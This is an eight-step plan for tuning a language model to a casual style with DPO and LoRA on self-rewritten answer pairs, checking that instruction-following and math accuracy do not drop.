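1. Try a system prompt with a few examples and run the benchmarks with it. If the style is strong enough and lasts through long conversations, stop here. The support comes from work on emotion and personality, which is close to style. The benchmark run also shows how accurate the model is in the casual style.

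2. Have the model write a plain answer to each of 2,000 varied prompts, then rewrite it casually while changing as little as possible. Discard pairs in which the facts differ, one answer is much longer, or the model claims to be human. Kim and colleagues kept most of the alignment gain with about 2,200 pairs, but on helpfulness and harmlessness data. The case for using the model's own answers comes from training on refusals, mathematics and instruction following.

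3. Add 500 pairs in which an instruction restricts the style, such as a word limit or a request for a bare number, and always choose the answer that obeys. The repeated IFEval losses in style runs are the reason for this step. The proportion is a guess, to adjust after the first run.

4. Train with DPO for one pass, with β = 0.1 and LoRA at rank 8. In batches of 32, the 2,500 pairs give about 79 updates, so save a checkpoint every 10. Çalık and Akkus used these values of β and rank for style, and the value of β also did well in Kim and colleagues' tests on general preferences.

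5. At each checkpoint, measure KL divergence on a fixed set of style prompts, along with the probability of the chosen answers. If either worsens quickly while the style hardly improves, lower the learning rate or stop. The evidence for KL divergence comes mainly from mathematics, science and safety experiments. If the chosen answers keep becoming less probable, add a small likelihood term, preferably one with a reference model.

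6. Take the two or three best checkpoints and test each with the adapter at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% strength. The merging results that support this step come from safety and instruction training. Plot style against loss for every version, including the system prompt from the first step.

7. Choose the version with the most style whose upper limit of loss is below 3 points on IFEval and 2 on GSM8K, then confirm it on new questions. A 3-point limit may require more prompts than IFEval contains. The final test should also include mistaken and upset users, as in the warmth experiments.

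8. If no version passes, generate new pairs from the best checkpoint for a second round, or try gradient projection with instruction-following and mathematics examples. New answers in each round reduced forgetting in SFT on instruction following and knowledge, and projection did so in safety training. If that also fails, keep the adapter separate and switch it on only for conversation.
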